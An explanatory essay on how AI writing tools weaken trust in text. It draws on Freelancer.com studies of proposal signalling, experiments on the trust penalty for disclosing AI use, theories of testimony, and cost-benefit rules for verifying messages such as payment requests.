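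Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, employers valued tailored proposals highly. A proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored (a typical difference between applications) was estimated to improve a freelancer's chance of getting the job as much as cutting the price by $25.67. Tailoring took a little effort. Freelancers spent an average of about a minute and a half between opening a job post and applying, and the same person's proposals were more tailored when she spent longer.

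In April 2023 Freelancer.com gave paying members a tool that writes a proposal with one click. Proposals written with the tool were less tailored when they took longer, so tailoring was no longer a sign of effort. The table compares the period before ChatGPT with the months after 26 March 2024. The simulated rows instead compare two versions of the earlier market.

| Result | Before | After | Basis |
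|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, out of 18 | 5.2 | 7.5 | Observed |
| Price cut worth as much as one standard deviation of tailoring | $25.67 | $14.85 | Estimated from real choices |
| Extra chance of a five-star result per point of score | 1.7 percentage points | None | Observed among hired freelancers |
| Average winning bid | $108.02 | $102.68 | Simulated |
| Share of jobs filled | 40.9% | 40.2% | Simulated |
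| Hiring of the ablest fifth of freelancers | – | 19% lower | Simulated |
| Hiring of the least able fifth | – | 14% higher | Simulated |

For the simulated rows, Galdin and Silbert built a mathematical model of the pre-ChatGPT market, then removed the written signal and kept everything else the same. Employers in the model could still see prices, countries and reputations, but these explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. More able freelancers also tended to have higher costs, so they were hired less often when price mattered more.

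The simulated results are less certain than the others. They rely on estimates of ability, inferred from how much effort freelancers put into proposals and how they bid, on the assumption that effort comes more easily to abler people, as in Spence's theory. The simulation also removes the signal completely, whereas real employers in 2024 still valued tailoring more than half as much as before. If those employers had been hiring much weaker freelancers, one might expect more unfinished jobs, but the completion rate fell by only about 1%. Coding tools may have helped weaker freelancers finish the work, or the simulation may overstate the damage.

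Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same website over eight months of 2023. They used a simpler measure of tailoring, based on how many important words a letter shared with the job post. After the writing tool arrived, the link between tailoring and callbacks (private conversations with the employer) weakened by 52%. It weakened by 51% among employers who had hired through the site before and by 28.5% among those who had not, which suggests that experience helped employers notice the change.

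Employers relied more on freelancers' records instead. The link between a freelancer's reputation score and callbacks grew by 22%, though reputation didn't become more important in the final choice. Hires, completed jobs and wages stayed about the same. This is consistent with the simulation, in which jobs are filled almost as often but by different people. Both studies end before the much stronger models of 2025 and 2026, so a tailored letter is probably worth even less now.

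### Admitting to AI, or being suspected of it

If readers treat careful writing as a sign of effort, they should think less of a writer who says a machine did the work. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that students' trust fell by 16% when they learned a professor had used AI for grading, and that clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20%. Even people who often used AI themselves had less trust in those who disclosed it.

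In a later experiment, Schilke and Reimann (*How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, 2026) asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and showed them a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Some saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the others saw only a loading symbol. Trust in the director averaged 2.38 in the first group and 2.81 in the second, a difference of about half a standard deviation. The researchers repeated the experiment and got similar results.

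People who saw the disclosure found the director's working methods less typical and thought him less committed and less authentic. Schilke and Reimann argue that seeing his methods as unusual makes people doubt his commitment and authenticity. Their data fit this explanation but can't establish it, because participants rated everything in one sitting, and someone who already distrusted the director might have rated him lower on every question.

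Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) found a similar penalty both for messages that AI wrote entirely and for those it only helped with. The magazine article *The authenticity penalty* describes 16 experiments in which a total of 27,491 people rated creative writing. In 14 of them, readers gave significantly lower ratings to work they believed involved AI. However, *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), an experiment with news readers, found that only some ways of disclosing AI use lowered trust.

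Suspicion alone also does harm. In experiments that Jess Hohenstein and colleagues published in 2023, pairs of people chatted, some with the help of automatically suggested replies. People who used the suggestions came across as warmer and more cooperative, but those whose partners suspected them of using suggestions got worse ratings. Ordinary readers are poor at recognising machine writing, so some people who write their own words are rated worse too.

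A writer who cares only about being trusted therefore has a reason to keep quiet about using AI, but Schilke and Reimann found that people lose even more trust if somebody else exposes them. Silence pays only if

chance of exposure × trust lost through exposure < trust lost through disclosure

Suppose disclosing AI use lowers trust by 16 points and being exposed lowers it by 30, a figure invented for illustration. A writer then keeps more trust on average by staying silent, unless the chance of exposure is above 53%. If each text carries an independent 5% chance of exposure, the total chance passes that level at about 15 texts. A stranger sending one letter therefore has little reason to admit using AI, while someone who writes to the same colleagues every week has a good one. According to the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI work makes people trust you less*, it's unclear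 whether the penalty for disclosure will fade as AI becomes more common.

### The argument that trust in writing will collapse

These findings can be assembled into a pessimistic argument:

1. Readers trust a stranger's text largely because of how well it is written.
2. Good writing deserved that trust because it cost incompetent and dishonest people more to produce.
3. Language models have removed the difference in cost.
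4. Readers can't tell which good writing still took care and knowledge, so they discount all of it.
5. Honest writers then gain nothing by taking care, and they stop.
6. Writing gets worse until nobody relies on it.

The last three steps resemble George Akerlof's 1970 account of the market for used cars. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones offer an average price, owners of good cars refuse to sell at it, and the average car for sale gets worse.

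The Freelancer.com studies support the claim about cost, at least for job applications, and give some support to the claim that readers discount everyone's writing. Cui and colleagues found that the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 70% for letters written with the site's tool and by 36% for letters written without it. Some of the people who didn't use the tool had probably used ChatGPT, so the 36% drop doesn't only reflect a loss for people who wrote their own letters.

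The claim that honest writers will stop taking care has less support. Freelancers who used the tool submitted most of its drafts within a minute, but those who spent longer editing did better. An extra 3.2 minutes of editing was associated with a rise of 0.29 percentage points in the chance of an offer, from an average of 0.44%. Cui and colleagues warn that this may not be cause and effect, since people may edit more when a job suits them. Still, one would not expect this pattern if careful editing no longer helped.

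The comparison with used cars also assumes that buyers have no other information. Employers on Freelancer.com could see applicants' work histories, and they kept hiring at the same rate. The argument is strongest where a reader has only the text, as with a first-time applicant or a stranger's letter.

### What trust in a text rests on

The first premise, that readers trust writing for its quality, leaves out most of the reasons people have for believing testimony, the philosophical term for what others tell them. David Hume thought people should believe testimony only as far as experience has shown it to be reliable. Thomas Reid replied that people are naturally inclined to believe others and are right to do so unless they have a reason for doubt. More recently, Elizabeth Fricker has sided more with Hume, arguing that listeners should always watch for signs that a speaker is insincere or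 incompetent.

Language models affect each view differently. A follower of Reid has to decide whether the ease of producing fluent fakes is itself a reason to doubt every message. A follower of Hume can lower her trust in unsolicited letters while trusting her bank's signed messages as much as before, because her experience of the two differs. Fricker's alert listener has lost some of the clues she relied on, such as clumsy wording in a letter supposedly from a lawyer.

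Richard Moran, by contrast, thinks that telling somebody something is like giving a guarantee. The speaker takes responsibility for its truth, and the listener is entitled to rely on that. This fits the case of the manager who signs an email that AI drafted. It also explains why an anonymous post that no one takes responsibility for gives a reader so little reason to believe it, however well it is written.

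On this view, a reader has four main reasons to rely on a text. Its author has a good record, it arrived through a channel that is hard to fake, the reader can check what it says, or somebody will suffer if it is false. All four still satisfy Spence's condition. The holder of a key can sign a text digitally with a click, but a forger would have to steal the key first. A good rating on Freelancer.com comes after a paid job, so faking a long record takes money or work. False statements are riskier for someone others can sue or dismiss than for someone they can't find.

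A good objection to this view is that checking takes time, and readers have far more to check when text is easy to produce. The average job in Galdin and Silbert's sample attracted 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards. Tailored applications used to help employers decide whom to look at more closely, and a reputation score can't do that for people without a reputation. Trust may therefore survive among people who know each other or have public records, but become much harder for strangers to earn.

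### Who gains and who loses

Able newcomers probably lose most. Galdin and Silbert estimate that, on jobs worth at most $250, employers valued a freelancer with a strong reputation about $87 more than one who had never had a job on the site. A tailored proposal helped an able newcomer close part of that gap. Weak newcomers gain because employers now find it harder to tell them from strong ones. Able newcomers could lose more in other markets, since, as Cui and colleagues point out, first-time job seekers and college applicants may have few other ways to show what they can do.

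AI writing tools help people who write in a second language. Fluent English used to take them more effort than it took equally capable native speakers, so it was a partly misleading signal of ability. Cui and colleagues cite research by Emma Wiles, Zanele Munyikwa and John Horton in which software that corrected applicants' writing increased hiring without making employers less satisfied. The benefit may be small for coding work, because before ChatGPT employers on Freelancer.com placed no measurable value on the four general questions, one of which was about clear English. But a second-language writer whose prose suddenly improves may arouse suspicion.

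Well-known people benefit when readers rely on reputation, but their names also become more attractive to impostors, and models have learned the styles of people who publish a lot. A well-known person keeps most of the benefit if she gives readers a reliable way to confirm her messages.

Anonymous writers, who were trusted little to begin with, lose the most trust when AI can imitate a person's style. They have no record and no one can hold them responsible, so readers used to rely heavily on how knowledgeable and sincere they sounded. A whistleblower who supplies documents that a journalist can verify is much easier to trust than one who only describes them. A pseudonymous writer can also build a record under one name by signing each post with the same key.

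### Matching the check to the stakes

A reader can't verify everything, so she should first decide what she is going to do because of the text, and what she would lose if it were false. A check is worth making if

p × c × L > k

where p is the probability that the text is false or fake, c is the share of fakes that the check would catch, L is the loss it would prevent, and k is the cost of the check. The reader can only guess some of these numbers, but a rough guess is often enough. If no good check exists, she can reduce L by risking less, waiting, or choosing something she can undo.

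A colleague's casual note recommending a restaurant isn't worth verifying. If there is a 10% chance that the recommendation is worthless and a bad lunch costs $10, even a perfect check would save only $1 on average. The time and awkwardness of calling her to ask whether she wrote the note would outweigh that. Whether she used AI hardly matters either, though it would matter more in a note of thanks or condolence, where much of the value lies in the effort the writer made.

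A casual message can have high stakes. For example, anyone who stopped searching for Jenny Nicholl because of the message from her phone that said "camping was great" could have been abandoning someone in danger. The right check in such a case is to speak to the person.

An employer reading a job application needs to know whether the candidate can do the work, and asking whether AI wrote the letter is a poor way to find out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one applicant in five is capable. Before language models, 80% of capable applicants and 20% of the others sent a well-tailored letter, so such a letter had a likelihood ratio of 4 and raised the probability that its sender was capable from 20% to 50%. If 90% of capable applicants and 75% of the others now send one, the ratio is 1.2 and the probability rises only to 23%.

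If 80% of capable people and 20% of the others pass a short supervised task, passing it would raise that 23% to about 55%. The employer should spend less time on letters and more on the task, and offer it to some applicants with no record or an ordinary letter. If the job allows AI, the task should too. Galdin and Silbert suggest short trial contracts, which let an employer learn about someone's ability from paid work. The letter still gives the employer claims to check, for example by calling a past employer.

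A payment request needs the strictest check. Suppose an email that appears to come from a manager asks a clerk to send $50,000 to a new account. If phoning the manager on a known number costs $10 of staff time and catches nearly every fraud, the call is worth making whenever the chance of fraud is above about one in 5,000.

No result from a style test can bring the risk that low in a typical case. Suppose the chance of fraud is 1% before any test and the email matches the manager's style. If the impostor imitates as well as Gemini 3 Pro did, the match has a likelihood ratio of 2.8, which leaves a chance of fraud of about one in 280. If the impostor is a stranger who doesn't try to imitate the manager, the ratio is 18 and the chance is still about one in 1,800. In both cases, the clerk should make the call before considering whether the email sounds like her manager.
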